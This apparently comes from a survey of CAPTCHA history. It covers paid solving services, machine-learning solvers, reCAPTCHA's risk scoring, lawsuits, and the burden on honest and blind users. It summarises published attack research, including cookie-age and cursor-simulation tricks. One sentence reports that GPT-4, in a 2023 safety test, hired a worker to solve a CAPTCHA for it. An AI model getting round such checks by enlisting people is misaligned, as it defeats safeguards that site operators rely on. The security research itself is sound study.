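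reCAPTCHA was a harder target. It showed two words, of which it knew only one, and used people's answers to the other to digitise old print. In December 2009 news spread of a program by Jonathan Wilkins that could read it. Motoyama and colleagues measured an accuracy of 30% on pictures from early 2008 and 18% on pictures from late 2009, against 75–90% for paid workers. By 24 January 2010 reCAPTCHA had changed its pictures again, and nobody updated the program.

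If a site allows five tries per visit, a solver that is 30% accurate gets through about 83% of the time. But heavy use of such a solver also lowers the site's overall pass rate, and a site that monitors this rate can treat the drop as a sign that it should change the puzzle.

The researchers put numbers on the choice between writing software and hiring people. Let a solver cost C to write and answer correctly with probability a, and let workers charge w per answer. The software becomes the cheaper choice after N tries, where

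N = C / (a × w)

With C = $10,000, a = 0.3 and w = $0.0005, the solver has to produce 20 million correct answers, which takes almost 67 million tries.

At a million answers a day, the entire industry needed about three weeks to produce twenty million. reCAPTCHA made up 38% of the challenges the researchers received as workers at PixProfit and under 4% at the other job site. Even at 38% of the whole market, a reCAPTCHA solver would have needed more than seven weeks to pay for itself, and reCAPTCHA changed its pictures in under six. These numbers are rough, but they suggest that the defenders' lead depended on reacting within weeks. Mr. E had tried software, which he called "a big waste of time," and found that each new solver soon stopped working.

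Motoyama and colleagues could examine only solving software that somebody sold or showed them, so they could have missed good private solvers, which services had every reason to keep secret. The owner of Captchabot, one of the eight services, told Krebs on Security (2010) that his workers saw only the puzzles his software had failed to solve. If that was true, software was already solving some of the puzzles that customers thought people were solving.

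Motoyama and colleagues also allowed that a technological breakthrough could reverse the situation. In their formula, changing the puzzle works because the attacker has to pay C again each time, so it stops working once one program can read new puzzles without new development. General image models later did this, and those tested in *Robot Visions* (2026) run on an attacker's own computer with no charge per puzzle.

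### What a correct answer establishes

When a paid worker solves a CAPTCHA, the test has worked as specified, because no program has solved it. But the website's operator wanted to know whether the visitor filling in the form was a person, and a correct answer shows only that a person somewhere read the picture. That used to be good evidence about the visitor, because the solver and the visitor were nearly always the same. Once answers are for sale, it is poor evidence, however hard the picture is for software to read. The buyer doesn't have to be a spammer, either. In a 2023 safety test, the AI model GPT-4 asked a hired worker to solve a CAPTCHA for it.

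Repeating the test doesn't help distinguish paid workers from ordinary visitors, because both are people, and the workers, who practise all day, probably do better. Making the test harder fails for a similar reason. Rick Wash, who had analysed CAPTCHAs as an economic screen with Jeffrey MacKie-Mason, explained why in a comment on Princeton CITP's *Cheap CAPTCHA Solving Changes the Security Game*. A screen works if raising the difficulty burdens unwanted visitors more than welcome ones, but when spammers hire people, the extra difficulty burdens both groups equally.

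To do better, a site would have to tell one person from another. One of the eight services tried this on its own customers. To keep Westerners out, it asked applicants to type the name of Russia's prime minister in Cyrillic. Motoyama and colleagues considered whether sites could use such questions to shut out foreign workers, but nobody knew how to produce them in large numbers without also rejecting many of the right people. (DeCaptcher relied on the ordinary kind. When Krebs opened an account there in 2010, it asked him to solve a CAPTCHA.)

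### A cost instead of a barrier

Motoyama and colleagues concluded that a CAPTCHA is best understood as a charge on each automated visit. A spammer who pays c for the answer that opens an email account and earns r per message breaks even after c / r messages. An earlier study of pharmaceutical spam had estimated r at about $0.00001. At $1 per thousand answers, c is $0.001, so the spammer breaks even after about 100 messages. The researchers warn against taking this figure too literally because it rests on a single study of spam sent without webmail accounts.

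By this calculation, a spammer loses money if the site closes the spammer's accounts before the hundredth message. The site can hold back more expensive checks, such as a code sent to a phone, until an account approaches that point, so most honest users will never see them. Google was already doing something similar in 2010. It asked for a phone code only after the applicant had passed a CAPTCHA and something else looked suspicious, such as several sign-ups from one address. Gmail accounts had been selling for about $8 per thousand on the underground market, but the researchers heard that they had become hard to find at any price.

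On this view, a CAPTCHA stops abuse that earns less than the price of an answer, so it stops less abuse as the price falls. At the 2007 wage of $10 per thousand answers, the same spammer would have needed 1,000 messages to break even. Mr. E had thousands of customers who still found answers worth buying, but between five and ten of them accounted for 75% of his traffic.

CAPTCHAs also take up honest visitors' time, which is worth more than the fee for a paid answer. A Princeton CITP post put that fee at $0.002 and remarked that most people in rich countries would gladly pay it to avoid CAPTCHAs altogether. For someone who earns $15 an hour, ten seconds is worth about four cents, 20 times as much. The post expressed doubt that anyone had the data to show whether so small a fee deters enough abuse to justify the burden on honest visitors.

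### The market since 2010

Solving services have changed their methods more than their prices. In *C-FRAME*, Nguyen, Subramani and colleagues studied six services in 2023 and found that they charged about $1–4 per thousand solves. The puzzles were no longer mostly text, and websites usually got them from an outside provider. The provider decides whether a visitor has passed and issues a *token*, a short-lived code that the visitor's browser sends to the website as proof. Workers now get tokens directly from the provider, and the service passes them on to its customers. This works because, as *ThermoCAPTCHA* (2026) points out, nothing ties a token to the machine it was issued to. This separates the person who passes the test from the visitor who benefits even more cleanly than typed answers did.

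Nguyen and colleagues ran four simulated workers at two services for 92 days and logged 425,257 customer requests aimed at 1,417 sites, without solving any. More than half were for Twitter, mostly attempts to create accounts. Others came from people trying to buy Taylor Swift tickets in Brazil, get visa appointments for Spain or download court records. Two services can't represent the whole market, but these requests show that by 2023 demand extended well beyond spam.

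Working conditions had hardly improved by 2021. In F5's *I Was a Human CAPTCHA Solver*, Dan Woods describes signing up with a service that year and earning seven tenths of a cent for 23 text puzzles. He estimated that 11 hours of non-stop typing would earn $1.20. Workers received 40% of what customers paid for text puzzles and about a third of what they paid for reCAPTCHA. F5 sells protection against bots, so it has an interest in showing that CAPTCHAs fail.

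Software has taken over some of the work. *An Object Detection based Solver for Google's Image reCAPTCHA v2* (2021) compared its own program with five human services on 500 challenges each. The program did better than two of the services and slightly worse than the other three, and it was more than 3.5 times as fast as the fastest service. *How Secure is Your Website?* (Jin, Huang and colleagues, 2023) tested five services for a day, four that advertised human workers and one that advertised only software. The software service was the cheapest for every type of puzzle, was usually the fastest, and solved over 80% of most types. The researchers inferred from its speed and prices that it used no people. It failed on FunCaptcha, whose puzzles require spatial reasoning, but so did two of the human services.

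Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues (2026) tested seven solving services in July 2026 for *Broken Gates*. The services passed every CAPTCHA that relied on a visible challenge but averaged 23% on reCAPTCHA v3, which shows no puzzle and instead scores the visitor's behaviour and history. They charged $0.10 to $5.00 per thousand CAPTCHAs.

| Source | Year | Workers' pay per 1,000 | Customers' price per 1,000 |
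|---|---|---|---|
| Motoyama and colleagues | 2010 | $0.50–1 | $1–20 |
| Krebs on Security | 2012 | $0.35–1 | $0.70–1 |
| F5 | 2021 | $0.30 (text), $1.01 (reCAPTCHA) | $0.75 (text), $2.99 (reCAPTCHA) |
| Jin and colleagues | 2023 | $0.26 (text), $1 (images) | $0.40–1.39 (text), $0.60–3.99 (other types) |
| Ousat and colleagues | 2026 | not reported | $0.10–5.00 |

The rows cover different services, and the pay figures for 2012, 2021 and 2023 each come from just one service, so small differences between years mean little. Still, text puzzles have become cheaper to have solved, while newer types cost about as much as text puzzles did in 2010. Jin and colleagues also found that, for reCAPTCHA v3, services charged more for workers to whom Google gave a better score.

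Hired people may also still be cheaper than some AI models. *COGNITION* (2025) calculated the expected cost of a pass for an attacker who rents a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text. The cost was under ten cents for the CAPTCHA types that such models solve well, and ten to a hundred times higher for six harder types. A worker's answer costs a fraction of a cent. An attacker trying to save money in late 2025 would have had good reason to hire people, at least for the harder types, if a solving service supported them.

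Nobody knows how big the business is. Ousat and colleagues cite an estimate by Gao and colleagues of between $4.8 million and $128.1 million a year, a range too wide to establish much except that the business is small. The abuse that the answers make possible can be worth far more.

### Going to court

Several American laws could be used against the trade, though none was written for CAPTCHA workers. Ticketmaster won a default judgment against RMG Technologies, which sold software for bypassing its CAPTCHA, under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act's ban on circumventing access controls. Motoyama and colleagues thought it a stretch to apply that ban to a person who merely reads a picture. The BOTS Act of 2016 prohibits bypassing security measures to buy event tickets and reselling tickets obtained that way, but Nguyen and colleagues recorded attacks on 17 ticket sites in 2023.

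Microsoft took the largest action in December 2023, when a federal court in New York let it seize the websites of a group based in Vietnam that it calls Storm-1152. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting the gateway services to cybercrime* (2023), the group had created about 750 million fraudulent Microsoft accounts for sale. Three of the four seized sites sold CAPTCHA solving, and GeekWire's *Microsoft targets CAPTCHA cracking bot ring allegedly responsible for 750M bogus accounts* reports that at least one of them got its tokens from a fleet of bots. American Banker's *Court orders shutdown of websites said to target Microsoft, aid hackers* reports that the judge found good cause to believe the group had engaged in racketeering and trademark infringement, among other things.

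Microsoft said it wanted to raise criminals' costs, and it didn't expect to end the trade. Within two months the group had announced a new solving site, this time boasting of its experience in AI, and Microsoft seized that site in July 2024. A Microsoft spokesperson quoted in CyberScoop's *Microsoft seizes domain used by Vietnamese group to sell fake accounts, services* said the group had been creating about a million accounts a week before the first seizure and about a million in total since, a drop of more than 95% in the weekly rate. (At a million a week, 750 million accounts would have taken over 14 years, so the group must once have worked much faster, or one of the figures is wrong.) The figures cover one group and come from the company that sued it, and they don't show how many of its customers bought elsewhere.

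Copyright law has proved less reliable. In December 2025 Google sued SerpApi, a company that collects and resells Google's search results, for getting around its security measures (DeLaine Prado, 2025, *Why we're taking legal action against SerpApi's unlawful scraping*). Google relied on the same anti-circumvention rule as Ticketmaster, although SerpApi is a scraping company, not a solving service. Masnick (2026) reports in *Judge Rejects Google's Attempt To DMCA Its Way Out Of Being Scraped* that the judge dismissed the suit in July 2026 but allowed Google to refile.

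## General recognition defeats text and then pictures (2011–2024)

In 2010, defenders had an advantage because attackers had to pay a programmer again for every new puzzle. Between 2011 and 2018, researchers cut that cost, the C in Motoyama and colleagues' formula, from months of skilled work to a few hundred labelled examples and some computer time. The photographs that replaced distorted text remained effective a little longer.

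### One tool for many designs

In *Text-based CAPTCHA Strengths and Weaknesses*, Bursztein, Martin and Mitchell (2011) tested a single program, Decaptcha, on the text CAPTCHAs of 15 popular websites. As was usual, it separated the characters before reading them, but its parts were interchangeable. One removed speckles, another removed long lines, and another estimated where to cut touching letters. To attack a new design, the researchers chose a combination of parts and trained the reading step on up to 500 labelled challenges.

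They called a design broken if Decaptcha could solve at least 1% of challenges it had never seen. They thought the older limit of 0.01% was too strict because even random guesses sometimes succeed. Decaptcha broke 13 of the 15 designs by the new standard. Most of C had become the one-off expense of writing the program, which took at least a year. Seven of the designs needed no new algorithm, and the last three took less than three hours in total.

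Many sites had undermined their own defences. eBay, for example, crowded its digits together but always used six of about equal width, so Decaptcha could guess where to cut and got 43% right. Google and reCAPTCHA varied both the number and width of characters, and Decaptcha solved none of their challenges. The Register's *Popular CAPTCHAs easily defeated* (2011) reports that the news site Digg moved to reCAPTCHA after the tests. That was a reasonable choice at the time, but each site that switched increased the reward for breaking reCAPTCHA.

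### Reading without separating first

In *The End is Nigh* (2014), Bursztein, Aigrain and colleagues built a kind of solver that Chellapilla and Simard had only described, which compares different ways of dividing the image into characters. Their program marks every place where one character might end and the next begin, including many wrong ones. It scores each possible piece by comparing it with labelled examples, then chooses the answer with the most support across all the ways of cutting. Wrong cuts tend to produce pieces that resemble no letter, so recognizing the characters also helps the program find the right cuts.

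This took so much computing that early versions could take nine hours to process a 12-letter challenge. The researchers reduced the average time to about six seconds by discarding unlikely cuts and considering two letters at a time, though accuracy fell slightly.

| CAPTCHA | Decaptcha (2011) | Joint method (2014) |
|---|---|---|
| eBay | 43% | 51.4% |
| CNN | 16% | 51.1% |
| Baidu | 5% | 38.7% |
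| Wikipedia | 25% | 28.3% |
| reCAPTCHA | 0% | 22.7% |
| Yahoo | not tested | 5.3% |

The 2011 figures cover only the challenges that Decaptcha answered, including just half of CNN's, so the real improvement was larger than the table shows.

The program used the same settings for every site. To learn a new design, it needed well under 1,000 labelled challenges and a person to review some of its mistakes. An attacker could have bought the labels for a few dollars from the solving services, whose workers had earlier replaced solving software, though roughly one in eight labels would have been wrong.

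Two sites changed their puzzles during the research, which provided a small test of refreshing puzzles as a defense. Baidu switched to hollow letters, and the program's success rate rose from 39% to 55%. reCAPTCHA distorted its words more heavily, and the rate stayed at about 22%. The program needed no new code for either change. Only three years earlier, a change of pictures had been enough to defeat Wilkins's reCAPTCHA solver.

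Crowding the letters further was not a workable defense either. Bursztein and colleagues had Mechanical Turk workers read 16,000 six-letter challenges at eight different spacings, and ran their program on the same spacings. When the letters overlapped enough to bring the program's success rate close to zero, people read fewer than 20% of the challenges correctly.

Google had already gone further. Goodfellow, Bulatov and colleagues (2013), in *Multi-digit Number Recognition from Street View Imagery using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained a network with many layers to read house numbers in street photographs. They then trained a slightly modified version on the hardest category of reCAPTCHA words. The network never cuts up the picture. Given a picture X, it estimates the length L of the text and the character Sᵢ at each position i, and gives a string s of n characters the probability

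P(S = s | X) = P(L = n | X) × P(S₁ = s₁ | X) × … × P(Sₙ = sₙ | X)

The answer is the string with the highest probability. The older formula, s × rⁿ, applied to solvers that had to separate the characters correctly before they could read them. In the newer formula, every factor depends on the whole picture, and the network learns from examples where to look for each character.

It read 99.8% of 100,000 test words correctly. If the words had eight characters and errors were independent, it would have misread about one character in 4,000.

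Such accuracy required millions of training pictures, which Google could easily supply because it ran reCAPTCHA. An outsider could have paid about $1,000 to have a million pictures labelled, but would first have needed to download a million challenges without Google noticing. The 2013 network therefore showed what was possible, but the less accurate method of 2014 was more practical for an attacker.

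Von Ahn's group had expected attacks on CAPTCHAs to yield useful AI, but in this case the useful AI came first. Google wanted to put addresses on its maps, and it used the network to read close to 100 million house numbers before anyone needed it to read a CAPTCHA. A test built on a commercially valuable problem has to withstand progress by everyone working on that problem, most of whom have no interest in CAPTCHAs.

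After that, the main remaining obstacle for attackers was getting labelled data. In 2017 the AI company Vicarious published a vision model that learned the shapes of letters from very few examples and worked out which overlapping letters could have produced a given picture. It solved about two thirds of reCAPTCHA's text challenges. A year later, researchers in China and Britain trained one program to imitate a website's CAPTCHAs, trained a solver on the imitations, and then corrected the solver with real challenges. With this method, an attacker needed only about 500 labelled challenges and some computer time to train a solver for a new variant.

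A program that draws a CAPTCHA starts from the answer, so it can grade a test it can't pass. Imitation CAPTCHAs make good training data for the same reason, since anyone with a program that draws them has an unlimited supply of labelled examples. Once solvers could learn from examples, publishing a CAPTCHA's code, as von Ahn and colleagues had required, also gave attackers a source of training data. Keeping the code secret doesn't help for long, though, if an attacker can build a good enough imitation from a few hundred pictures.

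Bursztein and colleagues now warn on the web page for their 2011 study that generalised solvers have made its attacks and design advice obsolete. Google shut down reCAPTCHA's text version in March 2018.

### reCAPTCHA's second word

reCAPTCHA had started as a way to put visitors' effort to use. As The Christian Science Monitor's *reCaptcha* (2009) reports, text-recognition software got only about 80% of the words right in older books. Von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues, in *reCAPTCHA* (2008), proposed showing the words it could not read to people who had to solve a CAPTCHA anyway.

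No program had the correct answer for the unread word, so none could check what a visitor typed for it. reCAPTCHA therefore graded the visitor only on the other word of the pair, a control word with a known answer. The visitor's answer for the unread word counted as a vote, and the system accepted a reading once several people agreed on it. According to The Christian Science Monitor, the transcriptions were 99.1% accurate, about as good as those of professionals, and more than 100,000 websites used the service.

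The design assumes that someone who reads the control word carefully has read the other word carefully too. It also depends on visitors not knowing which word is which, since anyone who could tell them apart could type nonsense for the unknown word and still pass.

So the test collected pictures of difficult text with their correct readings, which is what a text-reading program learns from. The published studies don't show that visitors' answers trained the software that later beat the test. The reCAPTCHA puzzles that Goodfellow and colleagues used contained artificially distorted text, so the program that drew them presumably supplied the answers. Paid operators had typed in the house numbers. The solvers that later beat reCAPTCHA's picture puzzles learned from public photo collections and from pictures that researchers had labelled themselves.

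Regardless of whose labels went where, a weaker conclusion holds that tests chosen to collect useful labels probably won't last. A company has a reason to collect labels for a task only if software does the task badly and somebody wants software to do it well, so designers who choose tests this way choose tasks that other people are already trying to automate. This argument is based on incentives, and nobody has measured the effect.

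### Cats and dogs

Photographs made grading harder. A program in the 2000s could turn the word "cat" into distorted text but not into a convincing photograph of a cat, so somebody had to sort real photographs first.

Elson, Douceur and colleagues, in *Asirra* (2007), found a supply at Petfinder, a pet-adoption site with three million photographs. Asirra, the Microsoft test that DeCaptcha's workers later learned to solve, drew its 12 pictures of cats and dogs from this collection, which broke the rule against secret databases. But people found it easy, passing 99.6% of the time in under 30 seconds. The designers expected that, without a major advance in machine vision, a program would have at most one chance in 54,000. (That is lower than the chance of guessing a single challenge, so their figure must also have assumed some protection against repeated attempts.)

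In *Machine Learning Attacks Against the Asirra CAPTCHA* (2008), Golle trained a classifier on the colours and textures of Asirra's photographs of cats and dogs. It labelled 82.7% of them correctly. Passing a challenge required 12 correct labels in a row, so it would pass about 10% of the time (0.827¹²). Asirra's designers had estimated that a machine-vision attack would pass 0.2% of challenges, which corresponds to about 60% accuracy per photograph. Requiring many correct answers in a row had protected long strings of text, but it also magnifies the effect of improving a classifier. Raising accuracy per photograph from 60% to 83% increased the pass rate about fiftyfold.

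Asirra's designers had also proposed giving partial credit for nearly correct answers. Golle advised against it. If errors are independent, his classifier gets exactly 11 of the 12 photographs right in another 26% of challenges, so partial credit would help it much more than it would help people, who already pass 99.6% of the time. He was more positive about a "token bucket", a rule that makes passing harder for visitors who keep failing, and thought that with it Asirra could still balance security and convenience well. Paid workers were a bigger problem than a program that solved 10% of challenges, since by early 2010 they were solving almost half of them.

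### Grids of street scenes

Google's second version of reCAPTCHA, released in 2014, starts with a box to tick. Visitors who look suspicious must then select, for example, every photograph in a grid that contains a bus. By 2016 researchers could solve about 70% of these puzzles by classifying each photograph. Google replaced the simple pictures with cluttered street scenes, and this worked for a while.

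*An Object Detection based Solver for Google's Image reCAPTCHA v2*, by Md Imran Hossen and colleagues, measured how well image-recognition programs solved the new challenges. A classifier trained on over 98,000 images solved 21% of them. Ready-made image-recognition services solved between 19% and 47%, and Google's own service did worst. These programs name the objects in a picture, but they often missed the one the puzzle asked for. For example, if a square contained a car, a traffic light and the corner of a crosswalk, they might name the car and the traffic light but miss the crosswalk.

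An object *detector* is better suited to the task because it also shows where each object is by drawing a box around it. Hossen's team wrote a program that selected every square such a box touched. It passed 656 of 788 challenges (83%), taking 20 seconds on average. They trained it on a public photo collection and about 6,900 pictures that they had labelled themselves. Training took 17 days on a single gaming graphics card.

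In more than 10,000 challenges, the researchers found only 19 kinds of object, and five of them (buses, traffic lights, crosswalks, cars and fire hydrants) made up over three quarters of the challenges. This small range was a weakness, as it had been with Yahoo's 561-word dictionary, because a solver had to recognise only what the test asked about.

Google had also begun to add visual noise to some pictures. On the 52 noisiest, the detector found fewer than 60% of the target objects. After retraining on pictures that the researchers had degraded, it found 73%. Training on another 500 noisy pictures from reCAPTCHA improved the detector further. Site owners could choose a stricter security setting, but the setting made no clear difference. In 50 tries on each, the program passed 82% of challenges on the easiest setting and 84% on the strictest.

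The solver mostly failed when the researchers ran it in a browser that reCAPTCHA could recognise as automated, passing only 32% of challenges. In their logs, reCAPTCHA appeared to be rejecting many correct answers.

### When a correct answer is not enough

Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2*, investigated this more systematically. They fine-tuned a freely available object recogniser (trained it further for this task) on about 14,000 labelled pictures, and it identified 13 kinds of object with 82% accuracy. For puzzles that spread one scene over a whole grid, they used a ready-made version that knew nine of the 13 kinds and skipped the others. They kept this solver the same and changed only what reCAPTCHA could observe about the visit. For each setup, they recorded between 50 and 100 visits to Google's demonstration page and counted the puzzles reCAPTCHA set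 before it let the visitor through.

| Visitor and background signals | Median puzzles | Average puzzles | Most puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program, no cursor movement | 13 | 19.2 | 91 |
| Program, simulated cursor movement | 5 | 8.4 | 58 |
| Program, cursor movement and a real person's browsing history | 2 | 2.7 | 8 |
| Person, same browser and history | 2 | 3.5 | 15 |

The program passed on every visit in the table, which is why the paper's headline figure is 100%. In another setup, where reCAPTCHA could link the program's visits to each other, the program got through about 20 visits and then stalled. The researchers stopped after roughly 200 puzzles in a row.

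The headline figure is the share of sessions in which the solver eventually succeeded, with unlimited retries. Plesner and colleagues compare it with the 68–71% of earlier solvers, but those figures are shares of individual challenges solved. A session that takes 91 puzzles counts as a success by the first measure, though few websites would let a visitor try that many.

The differences between the rows are more informative. Removing the browsing history and the cursor movement raised the average from 2.7 puzzles to 19.2. If every puzzle were a separate chance to get through, the program's chance per puzzle would have dropped from 37% to 5%. The same solver answered in both cases, so something other than its ability to recognise a bus must have changed how many puzzles it needed, most likely the background signals that the researchers had changed. The person's result also suggests that recognition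 wasn't the only factor, because someone who presumably knows what a bus looks like needed 3.5 puzzles on average, even with a real browsing history.

The answers still mattered. Plesner and colleagues never tested this directly by giving wrong answers with convincing background signals. Hossen's team did submit deliberately flawed answers to one type of puzzle, in which new photographs replace the ones a visitor clicks. With one square wrong or missing, they passed at most 6% of the time. Together, the studies suggest that correct answers were necessary to pass reCAPTCHA but not always sufficient.

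In 2013, Goodfellow and colleagues at Google had similarly written that distorted text served "increasingly as a medium to capture user engagements", and that reCAPTCHA used many cues to judge a visitor. They said their solver, which was 99.8% accurate, did not make the service as a whole less effective, but they conceded that distorted text alone was no longer much of a test.

The comparison between program and person is weaker evidence. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.11), but the experiment tested only one person, and a small experiment can easily miss a real difference. The puzzles also differed, because reCAPTCHA mostly gave the person the kind in which new photographs keep appearing and mostly gave the program fixed grids.

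### How people did on the same tests

For *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (2023), Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues had 1,400 Mechanical Turk workers solve 14,000 CAPTCHAs of the kinds popular websites then used. They compared the workers' results with the best published results for programs.

| CAPTCHA | People: time | People: accuracy | Program: time | Program: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
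| Distorted text | 9–15 s | 50–84% | under 1 s | 99.8% |
| reCAPTCHA picture grid | 15–26 s | 81% | 17.5 s | 85% |
| hCaptcha picture grid | 18–32 s | 71–81% | 14.9 s | 98% |
| Geetest slider puzzle | 28–30 s | not available | 5.3 s | 96% |
| reCAPTCHA tick-box | 3.1–4.9 s | 71–85% | 1.4 s | 100% |

Searles and colleagues conclude that programs can beat people on both speed and accuracy, but some rows support this better than others. The programs' figures come from studies published between 2013 and 2021, which used different challenges from the ones the study's participants saw. For text, the 99.8% is Google's result on reCAPTCHA words, while the people's "accuracy" is how often they agreed with each other, with a difference in capital letters counted as a disagreement. If capitals don't matter, people agreed on 73–93% of challenges, still well below 99.8%, so programs had probably overtaken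 people at reading distorted text by 2013.

The program also has a clear lead over people on hCaptcha, a rival of reCAPTCHA. On reCAPTCHA's own grids, the two were about level. Hossen's program solved 85% of the more common type of puzzle and 83% across all types, compared with 81% for people. Their times were also close. People who solved the puzzle directly took about 18 seconds, and those who met it while filling in a sign-up form took 22.

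The tick-box row measures something different from the other rows, because a tick can't be wrong in the way that a misread word can. Its 71–85% matches the share of participants whom Google let through without a picture puzzle, so it seems to record Google's assessment of them.

Programs had not clearly beaten people on price. In 2014 Bursztein and colleagues defended publishing their solver partly by arguing that building it would cost an attacker more than hiring people. For game-like puzzles, such as turning an object until it faces the right way, Searles and colleagues found no program results to compare with the 18–42 seconds people took.

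### What harder puzzles cost people

Except for the tick-box, every newer type of puzzle in the study took people longer than the distorted text it replaced. Making a puzzle harder did not reliably lower programs' success rates, but it could make people less accurate. On hCaptcha, people's accuracy fell from 81% on the easy setting to 71% on the difficult one. Older participants were slower, by an average of 0.09 seconds per year of age, so a 70-year-old would take about three and a half seconds longer than a 30-year-old.

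In the part of the study that tracked abandonment, 174 of the 574 people who started (30%) left before finishing. Those who met the CAPTCHAs while creating accounts were more than twice as likely to leave as those who knew they had signed up to solve CAPTCHAs. Doubling the pay halved the dropout rate in the first group but raised it by half in the second, which suggests that groups of 100 are too small for precise conclusions. The participants were also paid workers facing ten CAPTCHAs in a row, and a customer who faces one while making a purchase may behave differently.

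Studies of other groups found similar attitudes. *Dazed & Confused* (2023) followed more than 3,600 users of a university's account service over 13 months. The users found reCAPTCHA's tick-box easy and its picture puzzles annoying, and the researchers concluded that reCAPTCHA should be retired altogether. *User Perception of CAPTCHAs* (2024) surveyed over 250 students and Mechanical Turk workers. They disliked CAPTCHAs but accepted them as a necessary burden, though they might have been less willing to put up with them if they had known how well programs could solve them.

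CAPTCHAs are hardest on people who can't see them. Searles and colleagues did not test audio challenges because they found none on the 200 popular websites they inspected, but they list results from a 2009 study by Jeffrey Bigham and Anna Cavender. In that study, blind participants took 51 seconds on average to answer an audio challenge, compared with 10 seconds for people reading distorted text. Listeners got only 39–43% of audio challenges right, while readers got 80% of text challenges right.

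Programs can also solve audio challenges, and in one early study they solved up to 71% of them. According to Plesner and colleagues, reCAPTCHA responded to such attacks by limiting how many audio challenges a visitor may solve. The limit leaves fewer tries for a blind visitor who fails more often and needs more of them.

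## Scoring behaviour and reputation instead of answers (2014–2026)

The background signals that Plesner and colleagues varied in 2024 had been part of reCAPTCHA for about ten years. By 2013 correct answers had become cheap, and defenders wanted evidence that was harder to buy. That year Google began analysing how visitors behaved around a challenge as well as what they typed into it. Such an analysis produces a *risk score*, a numerical estimate of how likely a visitor is to be a bot, based on behaviour, device and history.

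### The tick-box and the invisible score

In December 2014 Google made this analysis the main test in a tick-box version of reCAPTCHA, introduced in *Are you a robot?* (Shet, 2014). Google examines what the visitor does before, during and after the click. If it is confident that the visitor is a person, the visitor passes at once. Otherwise, Google uses a puzzle to gather more evidence, or "elicit more cues", as Shet puts it.

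In one week, Google let through more than 60% of WordPress's reCAPTCHA traffic and more than 80% of the traffic at Humble Bundle, an online shop, without a puzzle. These figures don't show how many of those visits came from bots. By October 2018, about half of users were passing with a single click, according to *Introducing reCAPTCHA v3* (Liu, 2018).

The version that Liu announced runs in the background and gives the website a score, without showing the user a box or a puzzle. Google's *reCAPTCHA v3* documentation defines 1.0 as "very likely a good interaction" and 0.0 as "very likely a bot". The score has 11 possible levels, according to Google Cloud's *Interpret assessments for websites*.

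The website can set a threshold for the score (the default is 0.5) and ask anyone below it for further proof, such as a code sent to a phone. Liu also suggests combining the score with information Google can't see, such as a customer's past purchases, or using it to train the site's own fraud detector. Google had mostly decided who got a puzzle until then, but now the website's owner decides and deals with the consequences of mistakes, without knowing how Google arrived at the score.

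Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, offers a rival called Turnstile. It can show a tick-box or nothing at all, and in both cases it mainly checks the visitor's browser. According to the United Nations University (UNU), Turnstile avoids picture puzzles and relies on cryptographic puzzles and browser fingerprinting, which identifies a browser by its technical details. The visitor's computer solves the cryptographic puzzles without needing the visitor's attention. Solving them doesn't show whether the computer belongs to a person or a bot, but it adds a little computing time to every visit.

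Scores are now more common than puzzles. Ousat and colleagues inspected the landing pages of about 350,000 popular websites and found reCAPTCHA, Turnstile or hCaptcha on 35,786 of them. Of those, 67% used reCAPTCHA v3, 25% reCAPTCHA v2, 5% Turnstile and 3% hCaptcha. The method probably overstates v3's share, because Google advises site owners to put v3 on many pages, while puzzles usually appear on sign-up and login forms, which the researchers did not visit. Google has since moved both versions of reCAPTCHA into a broader product, Google Cloud Fraud Defense.

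### How signals become a decision

The evidence falls into four classes, and in each of them some honest visitors look unusual.

| Class of signal | Examples | People who may resemble bots |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | cursor path, typing rhythm, time between clicks | people who use a keyboard or assistive software instead of a mouse |
| Browser and device | browser version, how the browser draws a hidden test picture | people with old or rare browsers |
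| Network | IP address and its location | people who share an address or use a VPN, which relays their traffic through its own address |
| Account history | age of cookies, past use of the provider's services | people who browse privately or delete their cookies |

Google keeps its formula secret, but the textbook way to combine such evidence is Bayes' rule. Let Lᵢ be the number of times more common signal i is among bots than among people. Then

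odds that the visitor is a bot = odds before any evidence × L₁ × L₂ × …

Suppose one visitor in 50 is a bot, so the odds that a given visitor is a bot start at 1 to 49. A visitor arrives with no browsing history, which is five times as common among bots as among people, and from a data centre's network address, which is ten times as common. The odds rise to 50 to 49, or about even.

Multiplying is only valid if the signals are independent within each group, and often they aren't. People who use a VPN for privacy tend to delete their cookies too. In the extreme case where every visitor with a data-centre address also lacks a history, the missing history adds no information. The correct odds are then 10 to 49, which is a 17% chance of being a bot instead of 51%. A system that ignored this would count the same habit twice and misjudge the people who take the most care of their privacy.

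The last step turns the score into an action. Under the simplest rule, the site admits visitors who score above an upper cut-off, blocks those who score below a lower one, and gives the rest a puzzle or a phone code.

### What the tick-box was measuring

In *I Am Robot* (2016), Sivakorn, Polakis and Keromytis tested Google's tick-box by changing one thing at a time about a simulated visitor and recording whether Google demanded a puzzle.

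The age of Google's tracking cookie, a small file that lets Google recognise a returning browser, mattered most. From the ninth day after the cookie's creation, the simulated visitor could pass with one click, regardless of how much it had browsed, if at all. Cursor movement and the country the visit came from made no difference, and giving wrong answers every hour for a week didn't damage the cookie's standing. Using a new Google account made passing harder, since the account took 60 days to earn the simple tick-box, even after phone verification.

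In this respect, the system mostly checked a cookie's age, although Google described it as considering a user's entire engagement. Nobody had needed old cookies in bulk before, and Google did not limit their creation. The researchers created more than 63,000 in a day from a single machine. They also obtained between 52,000 and 60,000 tick-box passes a day from one IP address. A solving service charging $2 per thousand would have charged over $100 for that many.

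Google changed its risk analysis and its picture puzzles after the researchers reported this. The changes seem to have been substantial, since simulated cursor movement did help Plesner's program eight years later.

Sivakorn and colleagues also attacked the puzzles that less trusted visitors received. Visitors saw a sample picture and nine others, and had to pick the ones that matched the sample. The researchers' program labelled the pictures with existing image-recognition tools and solved 70.78% of the puzzles in about 19 seconds each. Using only offline tools, it solved 41.57%. It solved 83.5% of the puzzles in Facebook's picture test.

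reCAPTCHA made guessing easier by accepting answers that included one wrong picture along with all the right ones, although Golle had warned the designers of Asirra against partial credit. In 74% of puzzles, exactly two pictures matched. Someone who clicked three pictures at random would pass such a puzzle one time in 12, compared with one time in 36 for a random pair under strict marking.

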